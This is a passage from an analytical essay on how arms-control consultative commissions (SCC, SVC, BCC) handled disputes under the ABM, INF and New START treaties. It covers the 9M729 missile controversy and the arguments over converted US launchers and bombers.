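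The administration's position on the statements about theatre defences was weaker. In 1993 officials said that they were only clarifying the treaty. By 1996 they admitted that the agreement on slower interceptors would change it substantively, but suggested that Congress had already approved the change. Officials relied on the Justice Department's opinion about majority votes and on a defence law for that year that used the same target limits. Members of Congress objected that they had approved only the two limits, not the rest of a document they had not seen. In March 1997 the administration agreed to submit the statements to the Senate.

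The administration still hoped to avoid submitting the memorandum to the Senate. Spring (1997), in a Heritage Foundation paper titled *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, accused it of trying to bypass the senators. The administration needed their consent to changes in a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and they soon made it a condition that the president first promise to submit the memorandum. The administration protested that the two subjects were unrelated, but it lacked the votes to remove the condition and gave in.

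Some senators wanted the vote to protect their constitutional role. Others hoped to use it to attack the ABM Treaty, which they thought kept the country defenceless. If they defeated the memorandum, they could argue that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Clinton said he would submit the documents after the Russian parliament approved START II. It did not do so until April 2000, and Clinton never submitted them.

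### The commission or ratification

By then the American debate had moved from theatre to national defences. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. In 2000 Clinton proposed amendments to permit up to 100 interceptors at a single site, for a limited defence of the whole country, but Russia rejected them. Article I banned such a defence, so no agreement on interceptor speeds could have made it lawful.

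The technology that Agreed Statement D had anticipated was also getting closer to use. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group reported that planned tests, including tests of an airborne laser, could violate the treaty. Officials promised to postpone or change tests if necessary, and Presidents Bush and Putin discussed the treaty several times that year without agreeing. After the United States withdrew in June 2002, it was no longer obliged to discuss limits on lasers with Russia. Putin called the decision to leave a "mistake", and Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

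The SCC deserves some of the blame for the failure of the 1997 agreements. It took almost four years to write them and needed the presidents to settle the dispute over faster interceptors. But it produced usable numbers for a technology the treaty had left undefined, and in October 1998 its members signed a further agreement on implementation details. The agreements failed at ratification, though the Senate never voted them down. Clinton delayed them, first to wait for the Russian parliament and then while he sought larger changes to the treaty. Tying both statements to the disputed memorandum made matters worse, because even the fairly simple rule for slower interceptors could not take effect alone.

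Ratification probably would not have saved the treaty. It would have given Russia a formal right to question fast interceptors and made THAAD's legal position secure, but the Bush administration would still have wanted a national missile defence. Amending the treaty to allow one would have required Russian consent and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while withdrawing required only six months' notice.

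## The Special Verification Commission and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's commission had more urgent work than the SCC because, from the summer of 1988, American and Soviet inspectors were visiting each other's missile bases and needed rules on what they could carry, measure and photograph. Under the ABM Treaty, the two governments monitored each other from a distance. The SVC opened its first session in Geneva on 6 June, five days after the INF Treaty took effect. According to an official history hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the delegates agreed to temporarily use procedures that experts had drafted that spring. On 21 December 1989 they signed a fuller memorandum of agreement, whose six annexes covered notifications, equipment, and the inspectors' housing and meals.

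### Telling a permitted missile from a banned one

Some of the most delicate procedures concerned two similar Soviet missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres was well above the upper limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two had similar first stages and travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviets planned to keep assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, which had also made SS-20s, and to station some at former SS-20 bases. The Americans worried that a canister marked as an SS-25 might contain an SS-20.

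Up to 30 American inspectors could therefore live beside the Votkinsk plant and check what came out of it, although they could not go inside. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, a difference nobody could see through a closed canister. The inspectors could weigh and measure large railcars, use imaging equipment to look inside them, and have a canister opened eight times a year.

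At the bases, inspectors told the missiles apart by their number of warheads. The SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases while Soviet escorts confirmed the results. These measurements became the benchmark, and the December 1989 memorandum set out how to make later ones. If a reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50 percent, the missile counted as permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

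The memorandum did not prevent a dispute in early 1990 over CargoScan, an X-ray system the Americans had installed at Votkinsk. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and the storage of its tapes, among other things. In March they let three missiles leave the plant without X-ray images, although they opened one canister for the inspectors. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to the plant. The defence secretary's representative to the SVC led the American team. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the experts agreed over five days on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the system. The system was working by the end of the month.

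The two governments disagreed about how to operate a machine, which is much easier to settle than whether one of them has broken a treaty. The Soviets also had a good reason to cooperate, because they wanted to keep building the SS-25 and had to convince the Americans that the missiles they were building were SS-25s.

### When the commission stopped meeting

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections continued for another ten years and ended on schedule on 31 May 2001. Steven Steiner, the American representative on the SVC, said in a speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) that the United States had carried out 540 inspections and the other parties 311. He also thanked his Russian colleague, Mikhail Strel'tsov, for 13 years of work together on the commission.

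Sources disagree about when the SVC then stopped meeting. The Russian news agency TASS dates the break from 2000 in *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017), while Reif gives 2003 in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (2016). The official session numbers are more consistent with Reif's date. The December 2000 meeting was the 26th session, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The next well-documented session was the 30th, in November 2016, according to the State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). Three sessions must have taken place in between, so the break cannot have begun in 2000, though the numbers don't prove that the last of the three was in 2003.

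At the December 2000 session, the delegates settled how continuous monitoring at the factories would end. By then Russia had been complaining for about a year that an American rocket, the Hera, violated the treaty. The United States had built it from the two upper stages of an old Minuteman II missile and used it as a target in missile-defence tests. American officials were at first "puzzled" by the complaint and insisted that the Hera was lawful. Russia was still making the complaint in 2016.

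### A new missile and a public accusation

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty began with flight tests in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in western Russia. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but allowed naval and air-launched ones. A country could test those from land if it used a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one. American analysts therefore could not immediately tell whether the new cruise missile was illegal. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the analysts had learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017).

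The Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013, and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Some Republicans suspected that officials had kept quiet so that the Senate would approve New START in 2010. Christopher Ford, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff in 2017, recalls this suspicion in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (Ford 2025). He reports that people he knew who had worked on the intelligence denied it and said the analysis had simply taken a long time. His report is somewhat more credible because he is otherwise scathing about the Obama administration's response.

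The United States told Russia far more than it told the public. According to the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), it gave Russia the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the coordinates of the tests, and information about the missile's range. It left the evidence out of its annual public reports, presumably to protect intelligence sources, and for several years American officials did not publicly name the missile.

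Some allies could not see all the information either. Ford says that the United States could share everything relevant with the British, who belong to the same intelligence partnership, and that they accepted the finding first. The French and Germans resisted it much longer, partly because they did not want to admit that the treaty was failing. The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) argued that the limits on sharing made it easier for Russia to deny the violation and harder for other governments to press it. That is probably right, but it does not explain Russia's conduct in private, because a government that has the coordinates of a test and the names of the manufacturers can work out which of its own missiles the other side means.

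### Denials and countercharges

According to the State Department, Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed. In February 2017 the Kremlin's spokesman said nobody had formally notified Russia of any compliance issue (The Moscow Times, 2017). President Obama had written to President Putin in July 2014 about the American finding.

On 29 November 2017 Ford gave the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in a public speech. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, then acknowledged the missile, whose existence Russia had previously denied, but said there was no proof of a violation. He claimed that its range was much shorter than the United States alleged, according to RFE/RL (2017). Russia's position was now that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres.

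Russia also made three accusations, which Reif lists. The complaint about the Hera, a target rocket, was the first to reach the SVC. The treaty covered only missiles that delivered weapons, so the Hera seems to fall outside it, although Russia could reply that the same rocket with a warhead would be a banned missile.

Another Russian complaint was that a missile-defence launcher the United States was placing in Europe could also fire cruise missiles. Russia was worried about the launcher's capabilities, but the treaty's rule on launchers depended largely on what a country had tested them with. The United States denied any violation, and the State Department said it had given Russia a detailed explanation.

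The complaint about armed drones raised the question of whether the treaty covered a new technology. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A large armed drone fits this definition quite well, even though it takes off from a runway and normally returns. The negotiators probably did not have such aircraft in mind in 1987. The delegates could have used the SVC to agree on whether the definition covered them, much as the SCC had defined a test "in an ABM mode", but there is no public sign that they tried. Once each side was using its complaints to counter the other's, neither had much reason to drop one.

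### Five meetings of experts

By late 2018 American officials had raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times. Only five of these contacts were meetings of technical experts, two of them in the SVC.

| Date | Forum | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | US-Russian expert meeting | The State Department called it useful but said that it had not eased American concerns |
| April 2015 | US-Russian expert meeting | Russia maintained its denial |
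| November 2016 | SVC, 30th session | Both sides raised complaints and resolved none |
| December 2017 | SVC, 31st session | The parties affirmed the treaty's importance |
| June 2018 | US-Russian expert meeting | Russia maintained its denial |

The United States called the session of 15–16 November 2016, which delegations from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended. Afterwards, American officials would say little except that it had taken place. Reif (2016), in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, could not establish whether the delegates had made progress or agreed to meet again. The Congressional Research Service later concluded that they had made no progress. Russia seems to have begun deploying the missile in December 2016, sending one unit from Kapustin Yar to another base.

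On 9 December 2017 Ryabkov warned that new American sanctions might derail the next session, but the delegates met in Geneva from 12 to 14 December. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy* quotes an American press release saying that the parties thought the treaty still played "an important role" in international security. They did not agree, however, on whether one of them had broken it.

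On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend the treaty, and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. The same day, NATO's foreign ministers agreed that Russia was violating the treaty. In an earlier document, the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, NATO had said only that a Russian missile raised "serious concerns".

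Russia responded on 23 January 2019, when its defence and foreign ministries held a news briefing at an exhibition centre near Moscow and showed a component of the 9M729 system. A photograph of it accompanies Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The United States did not change its position, and on 1 February it announced that it was suspending its obligations and would withdraw. The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect in August 2019, although Ford dates it to September.

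### Why a parked missile does not show its range

The inspectors at Votkinsk had looked for a stage of a certain length or a canister with three warheads. The 9M729 dispute was about the missile's range, which nobody can determine by looking at it.

Engineers can estimate that distance with a standard formula for jet aircraft:

range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel consumption) × ln(starting weight ÷ weight without fuel)

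Fuel consumption here is the weight of fuel an engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. For an imaginary missile that flies at 860 kilometres an hour, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 and a fuel consumption of 0.8, the part of the formula in parentheses comes to 6,450 kilometres. If the missile weighs 1,500 kilograms, of which 450 are fuel, it can fly about 2,300 kilometres (6,450 × ln(1,500 ÷ 1,050)). If a heavier warhead replaces all but 112 kilograms of the fuel, the missile can fly about 500 kilometres. The two versions could look identical, but the treaty would ban the longer-range one and just barely allow the other.

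According to the Congressional Research Service, one test flight would probably not give observers enough data to estimate a cruise missile's maximum range, which depends on its altitude and route. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, but a cruise missile can turn, circle or land early. In September 2015, according to press reports cited by the Service, Russia tested the suspect missile to a distance within the legal limit, but American officials still thought it could fly much farther.

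A country could also exploit the treaty's different rules for naval and ground-launched missiles. It might test a naval missile to 2,000 kilometres from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty allowed, and then fire the same missile 400 kilometres from a truck. Each flight would look lawful to someone who did not know the missiles were the same, but together they would show that the country had a ground-launched missile with a banned range.

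A launcher may also fire several types of missile, as Russia's Iskander launcher does with ballistic and cruise missiles. Under the treaty, testing a banned missile from a launcher brought every launcher of that type under the ban. If Russia had fired a banned missile from an Iskander-type launcher, admitting it could have required Russia to give up many launchers as well as the missile.

### What an agreed demonstration could have proved

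A January opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) called on Russia to demonstrate its claim that the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres, and suggested that officials use the SVC to work out how. They could draw on some experience from Votkinsk, where weighing canisters, X-raying them and opening a few at random had been routine.

| Step in a demonstration | What it could have shown | What it would have left open |
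|---|---|---|
| Measuring the missile from outside | Whether it matched the missile the Americans had described | How much of the inside held fuel |
| Weighing it and measuring its fuel tank | A good estimate of its greatest range | Whether other 9M729s had the same tank |
| Letting inspectors choose a missile at a base | That Russia had not prepared a special one | Whether Russia kept different ones elsewhere |
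| Flying it until the fuel ran out | That it was illegal, if it passed 500 kilometres | Whether it could fly farther with more fuel or on another route, if it did not |
| Examining the launcher | How it differed from other launchers | What it had fired in earlier tests |

A violation would have been easier to prove than compliance. A single flight of 600 kilometres would have proved the American case, but a flight of 400 kilometres would have proved very little. Russia's best evidence would have been a small fuel tank in a missile that the inspectors had chosen. That could have reassured the Americans about the missiles in the field, but it would not have explained the tests that had made them suspicious.

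A demonstration would also have carried a risk for the United States. To confirm that Russia was showing the right missile, American experts would have needed to say which features they expected, and this might have revealed how they knew. Russia's ministries chose the object and the occasion for the January 2019 display. Showing journalists one component of a missile system could not establish how much fuel the missile held.

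### Late use, lost inspections or no wish to settle

One explanation for the failure is that the United States turned to the commission too late. It first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 but did not convene the SVC until three and a half years later, when Russia was about to deploy it. Reif reports that American officials had preferred direct, high-level talks. The Arms Control Association had long urged both sides to use the commission. A government can give up a missile more easily while still testing it. At a similar stage, the Soviets had quietly stopped using the SA-5 radar to track missiles. An early session would also have made it harder for the Kremlin to say in 2017 that nobody had formally told it anything.

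The experts met early, in September 2014 and April 2015, and Russia gave them the same answer that it later gave the commission. Russia could have called a commission session itself but did not, and according to the State Department, it requested none of the expert meetings held after 2014. A commission session would have differed mainly in having three more delegations, which probably would not have changed Russia's answer.

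The loss of inspections in 2001 is a better explanation, though it is easy to overstate. Afterwards the parties had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, and the Americans took years to determine that the missile was ground-launched. However, the old rights might not have helped much, because the treaty had never allowed inspectors to go wherever they had a suspicion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that in the last five years of inspections each side was entitled to only ten short-notice inspections a year, at specific sites listed in the treaty's data. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, counts 133 places where the Soviets had kept missiles, launchers and related equipment. The permanent inspectors were at a plant for ballistic missiles, while two other organisations, Novator and Titan, made the 9M729.

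The SVC could have tried to fill this gap, because its charter let the parties agree on measures to make the treaty more effective. They could have arranged visits to new sites or exchanges of data on cruise missiles. But both governments would have had to consent, and a government with a banned missile would be very unlikely to let inspectors see it.

The remaining explanation is that Russia did not want to settle. Its leaders had disliked the treaty for years. In October 2016 Putin said that almost all of Russia's neighbours had missiles of the banned range, while the neighbours of the United States did not make them. He added that Russia should still honour the treaty. Some Russians also thought the original bargain was unfair. Chekov (2024), writing in a Russian foreign-policy journal, notes that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and that the Soviets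 had to give up the Oka, a missile with a range under 500 kilometres.

Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty, but by denying a violation and staying in, it could build its missile while the United States still had to refrain from testing or making one of its own. This would explain why Russia kept professing support for the treaty and gave the experts so little information.

The United States also made little effort to find a compromise. The State Department wanted Russia to destroy the missile and its equipment under the treaty's old procedures. That demand was reasonable if the missile was illegal, but it left little to negotiate. Late in 2017, Congress told the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile of the same class, and the administration put Novator and Titan under export restrictions. Ford presents these steps as incentives for Russia to comply, but officials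 in Moscow may have concluded that the United States was preparing to leave the treaty whatever Russia did.

Even so, the unwillingness to settle seems to explain most of the failure. The Krasnoyarsk dispute had also remained deadlocked for six years, until Soviet leaders decided the radar was not worth keeping. Russia's leaders made no such decision about the 9M729. The lack of inspections helped them hold out, and the late start in the SVC probably made only a small difference.

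### The missile's use against Ukraine

The best public evidence about the missile's range appeared six years after the treaty ended. On 31 October 2025, Reuters reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had accused Russia of using the 9M729 against his country. A second senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August, and twice in 2022. A military source said one missile, fired on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Russia's defence ministry did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

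Ukraine is at war with Russia and had an interest in making the accusation, and the figure of 1,200 kilometres comes from a single unnamed source. The debris is stronger evidence. Reuters examined photographs from the village of Lapaiivka, where an attack on 5 October killed four people, and found the marking "9M729" on two fragments. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar at Middlebury College, thought the engine and other parts were consistent with what he expected of the missile.

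Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. If the fragments are genuine and Russia fired the missile from its own soil, it flew farther than the treaty had allowed, even if the unnamed source is unreliable. A launch from Belarus, which is much closer, would weaken this inference, but Reuters mentions no such launch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group in Washington, puts the missile's full range at 2,500 kilometres.

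Russia was free to improve the missile after August 2019, so a long flight in 2025 does not prove what the 9M729 could do when the SVC met. But it makes Russia's claim of a range below 500 kilometres much harder to believe, because Russia would have had to more than double the range of a missile it was already deploying. If the missile could already fly that far in 2017, an honest demonstration would have proved the American case.

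## The Bilateral Consultative Commission and new weapons under New START

In the 9M729 dispute, the two governments agreed on what the INF Treaty banned but disagreed about how far the missile could fly. Delegates to New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) had to deal with Russian weapons that the treaty did not describe, and with American launchers and bombers that the United States no longer counted but Russia still did.

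### What the BCC inherited from START I

The BCC took over from the JCIC, which had served START I. That treaty provided for twelve types of inspections and exhibitions, and JCIC delegates spent much of their time on procedure. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) reports that Russia questioned how the United States deployed its bombers, while American inspectors complained that they sometimes could not confirm the number of warheads on a Russian missile. The two sides also disagreed about notices of missiles leaving the factory, mobile missiles outside their permitted areas, and flight-test data.

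START I had strict rules on new and modified missiles. According to Semenov, Russia had to modify its Topol-M missile further before flight-testing it with several warheads, and could not put more warheads on its submarine-launched Sineva. The Russian military disliked these restrictions, which was one reason the two governments let the treaty expire in 2009. The negotiators of New START therefore wrote simpler and cheaper rules that left more to each country's choice. These rules were easier to comply with, but they gave the BCC less guidance when the parties disagreed.

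Some work done under START I carried over directly to New START. In February 2005, while START I was still in force, the United States held a demonstration at its Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia of the covers that American crews put over the front of a Trident II missile during inspections. The covers let inspectors count the warheads without studying their design. In 2014 the BCC agreed on a way to check that crews were still fitting the covers as they had in the demonstration. The Americans would twice measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor, and the Russian inspectors would read the results. The average had to be within three centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 centimetres for the other.

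### Eight published agreements

The published series of BCC decisions begins with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) and runs to eight agreements.

| Number | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February 2012 | Demonstrating the equipment for recording and playing back flight-test data |
| 2 | 7 February 2012 | Which part of a test flight the data must cover |
| 3 | 21 September 2012 | Which playback equipment each side could buy from the other |
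| 4 | 21 September 2012 | Seals on the containers that held inspectors' radiation detectors |
| 5 | 28 February 2014 | Measuring the cover on a Trident II missile |
| 6 | 20 October 2015 | A new deadline for the yearly discussion of flight-test data |
| 7 | 11 April 2017 | The list of American radiation detectors, and access to detectors during a visit |
| 8 | 24 October 2017 | Reporting dates for 2018, with one period ending on the day the treaty's limits took effect |

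The last three of the commission's eight agreements used the treaty's provision for changing the Protocol without an amendment. Agreement Number 7, for example, rewrote two items in a list of equipment and required inspectors to remove any detector that could measure radiation other than neutrons. None of the eight changed how many weapons a country could have or brought a new weapon under the treaty.

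Half of them concerned telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Under START I, a missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with, so telemetry helped the other side check the count. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors could check directly. Semenov writes that Russian negotiators therefore saw no need to exchange telemetry, but the US Senate valued it as a way of building confidence. The negotiators settled on a limited exchange, which Semenov thinks was too small to help the United States improve its missile defences.

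In Agreement Number 2, the BCC decided how much of each flight the data would cover. The data began when the missile's first-stage motor ignited and normally ended when the missile finished sending the command to separate its final stage from its dispensing mechanism, which releases the warheads. If the missile was carrying other objects into the upper atmosphere or space, the data ended at the command to separate the first of them. If the missile went out of control before any separation, the data ran for one more second or until the signal failed, whichever came first.

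If a missile finishes sending the separation command 190 seconds after ignition, its owner hands over 190 seconds of data. If the missile goes out of control after 70 seconds but keeps transmitting, the owner hands over 71 seconds. The owner must also explain where each measurement appears in the recording and how to recognise the separation command, so that the other side can tell whether the recording stops in the right place.

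With this cut-off, the other side got a good picture of how the rocket performed but not of how the dispensing mechanism then manoeuvred and released its warheads. A designer of missile defences would presumably have found the missing part more useful. Agreement Number 2 is a good example of what a commission can do when both governments accept an exchange in principle and only need to set its limits.

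### A new type of missile

A country that developed a new type of weapon notified the other side, exhibited the weapon and counted it towards the limits. Russia accepted this procedure for two of the systems that worried the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*, Russia said the treaty would cover the Sarmat, a large ICBM, and the Avangard, a rocket-launched vehicle that glides and manoeuvres towards its target.

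The Avangard was new technology, but Russia launched it on an ICBM, a type of missile the treaty already limited. Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. BCC delegates did not have to agree on a new definition, because they could keep counting the missile that carried it.

Existing categories were not always this clear. New START defined a mobile launcher as a mechanism for raising and launching an ICBM, together with the "self-propelled device" that carried it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) reports that some people asked whether this covered missiles on trains. A missile truck moves under its own power, but a railway wagon needs a locomotive. If Russia had deployed missiles on trains, the two governments could have used the BCC to agree that the definition covered them. If they had disagreed, Russia could have argued that part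 of the treaty did not apply to a familiar kind of missile because it travelled by rail.

### A new kind of weapon

New START limited ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Three other Russian weapons fitted these categories much less well, and none was clearly in any of them. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, Burevestnik is a ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft.

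Under Article V(2), the United States could raise Russia's new weapons in the BCC as new kinds of strategic offensive arms. Russia did not have to agree to count them, and it could keep building and deploying them during the discussion. The Congressional Research Service describes the article as a way for the parties to seek a resolution, which is generous because the article only grants a right to raise the issue.

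Putin had presented all three weapons in a March 2018 speech. That September Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said the United States had not yet raised its concerns about Russia's new weapons in the BCC. In February 2019 General John Hyten, who commanded American strategic forces, told senators that such weapons could eventually threaten the United States and that the two countries should expand New START to count them.

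Russian officials replied that some of the new systems should not count because they did not meet the treaty's definitions of a deployed missile launcher or a heavy bomber. In March 2019 Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said Russia was not interested in expanding the treaty. He said that if the two countries negotiated a new treaty covering these weapons, Russia would insist on also discussing American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

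The Russian officials' argument about definitions reasonably explained why New START did not already limit the weapons, but it did not answer the American question of whether the treaty should limit them. Article V(2) was meant for weapons that did not fit the existing definitions, since a weapon that fits one is not a new kind. Russia's own legislators had wanted the BCC to settle such questions before deployment, though they may have been thinking mainly of future American weapons.

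New START, the simpler treaty, also dropped a rule relevant to Kinzhal. Semenov notes that START I had prohibited the development of ballistic missiles launched from aircraft at ground targets. Kinzhal may not have been a strategic weapon, because of its shorter range, but under START I the JCIC could have discussed whether the ban applied to it.

The United States had little to lose by formally asking about Poseidon or Burevestnik, although Antonov had made clear what Russia would want in return. American experts focused instead on the treaty's extension. Some wanted to extend it and use the extra time to discuss the new weapons, while others wanted Russia to agree to count them before any extension. The two governments extended the treaty in February 2021 without adding any of the new weapons. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (December 2023) still listed Burevestnik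 and Poseidon among the subjects the United States could raise if the BCC met again.

### Converted submarines and bombers

By then the BCC's main compliance dispute was about old weapons. New START limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, in addition to its limits on deployed missiles, bombers and warheads. A country could reduce its total by converting launchers or bombers so that they could no longer be used to deliver nuclear weapons. The United States did this on a large scale before the deadline of 5 February 2018. Later that month, TASS reported the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that it could not confirm the results.

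| Equipment | Number | What the United States did | Russia's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II launch tubes | 56 | Disabled four on each of 14 submarines | They might still be able to launch missiles |
| B-52H bombers | 41 | Converted them to conventional use | They might still be able to carry nuclear weapons |
| Training silos | 4 | Did not count them | The treaty had no such category |

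The three groups add up to 101. In September 2022 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so the total was 901 if Russia was right.

The US Navy disabled a launch tube by removing the gas generator that ejects the missile and bolting the tube's cover shut, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). Under START I, the United States would have had to cut the whole missile section out of the submarine. New START let it choose among several procedures, including removing the gas generator, and an agreed statement allowed working and converted tubes on the same submarine. The United States only had to exhibit one tube of each type so that Russia could see the difference.

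Russia objected that the Navy could put the parts back. American officials seem not to have disputed this, but they pointed out that the treaty did not require a conversion to be permanent. While the treaty was in force, Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes were still disabled.

The Protocol required a country to carry out a conversion so that the other could "confirm the results". If the results were ambiguous, the converting country had to give a demonstration, but the Protocol did not specify what should happen if the other side was still unconvinced. The Congressional Research Service interprets the rules on bombers and silos to mean that the other party could not reject a procedure it had seen demonstrated. A country that found a conversion inadequate therefore had no clear way to insist on a better one.

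Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces at first said that Russia probably had a good case, because an intact tube that could hold a missile again seemed more like an empty launcher, which counted towards the limit of 800. After a reader pointed out the Protocol's list of procedures, it said that the Russian case was weaker than it had first thought but still had some merit. That seems right, since the United States had used a listed procedure, but a reversible conversion gave Russia less assurance than the old method of cutting up the submarine. Russia had also contributed to this outcome by complaining about the cost of the older procedures. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces understood those complaints to be one reason the new treaty was less specific.

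START I counted each Trident missile as carrying eight warheads, so missiles in 56 restored tubes could carry 448, more than a quarter of New START's limit of 1,550. But it would have been much simpler for the United States to put extra warheads on missiles in its working tubes than to reopen the disabled ones.

The bombers were harder to judge. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the main difference between nuclear and conventional B-52Hs was apparently a socket that connected a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. No bomber conversion is truly irreversible, so the treaty tried to compensate by requiring the two versions to look different and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, to operate from different bases.

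The training silos were the weakest part of Russia's complaint. New START counted "full-scale" silo launchers used for training, and the United States said its four training silos were replicas that could not launch anything. One of the bases had offered the public a tour of its silo. But the United States had counted these silos under START I, so it was fair for Russia to ask what had changed.

### What the talks on conversions achieved

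The two governments discussed the conversions in the BCC. In 2017 they considered a joint statement that would only have recorded their disagreement, but they did not issue one. Vladimir Ermakov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said the following spring that the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only when the United States fully complied with it. Antonov repeated the point in 2019. Russia agreed to the extension in 2021 although the dispute was unresolved. That May, it again said that the United States was 101 over the limit (The New Daily, 2021).

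The talks made progress on the submarines. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the two sides reached an understanding on extra measures that the United States would take voluntarily and that Russian inspectors could use during their visits. The department says Russia publicly acknowledged that these measures went beyond what the treaty required. The understanding covered the 56 launch tubes, over half of the disputed total, and let the United States offer more access without admitting a violation. The B-52H question remained open.

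Russian inspectors could not use the new measures because inspections had stopped. In February 2023, the Russian Foreign Ministry still accused the United States of wrongly excluding more than 100 weapons (*Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction*, 2023). The ministry called this extremely important in a treaty that balanced such weapons "to within one weapon".

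Some Americans thought the Russian demands were unacceptable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a Virginia think tank, argued that meeting them would have forced the United States to give up several Trident submarines and most of its nuclear bomber force, or make a comparable cut in ICBMs. That would have been true if the United States had counted all the disputed equipment again and removed other weapons to make room. It could instead have permanently disabled the same 56 tubes. It would have spent money and lost some future flexibility, but no working launchers.

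### From the last session to suspension

The commission's meetings had already become less regular. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which also kept the BCC from meeting that year, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The delegates resumed meeting in 2021. Their last session was that October, the Associated Press reported in *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023).

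Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That summer the United States wanted to resume inspections, and Russia replied that Western restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In August it refused an American inspection and temporarily withdrew its strategic sites from the inspection system. American officials said the Russians had visas and usable air routes and could take commercial flights. A commission should have been able to resolve a practical problem like this, and the two governments arranged a session in Cairo for late November.

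Russia postponed the session on 28 November, a day before it was due to begin. The Arms Control Association reported that Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine and America's alleged failure to implement the treaty fully. He said the session was postponed, not cancelled. American officials said every topic Russia had asked to discuss was on the agenda.

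New START's Protocol required a BCC session within 45 days of the date a party had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia let the deadline pass, and in January 2023 the United States formally found it in noncompliance. On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry said that any concession to the United States over New START, including a BCC session, would be "unjustified, untimely and inappropriate" until American policy changed. Russia thus treated a meeting the treaty required as a concession, even though it had complaints of its own to pursue there.

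On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later Russia formally notified the United States. New START had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. SIPRI reports that Russia accused the United States of a material breach over the conversions. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC. Russia promptly refused on the grounds that it had suspended the treaty, so the two governments could not use the commission to discuss whether the suspension was lawful.

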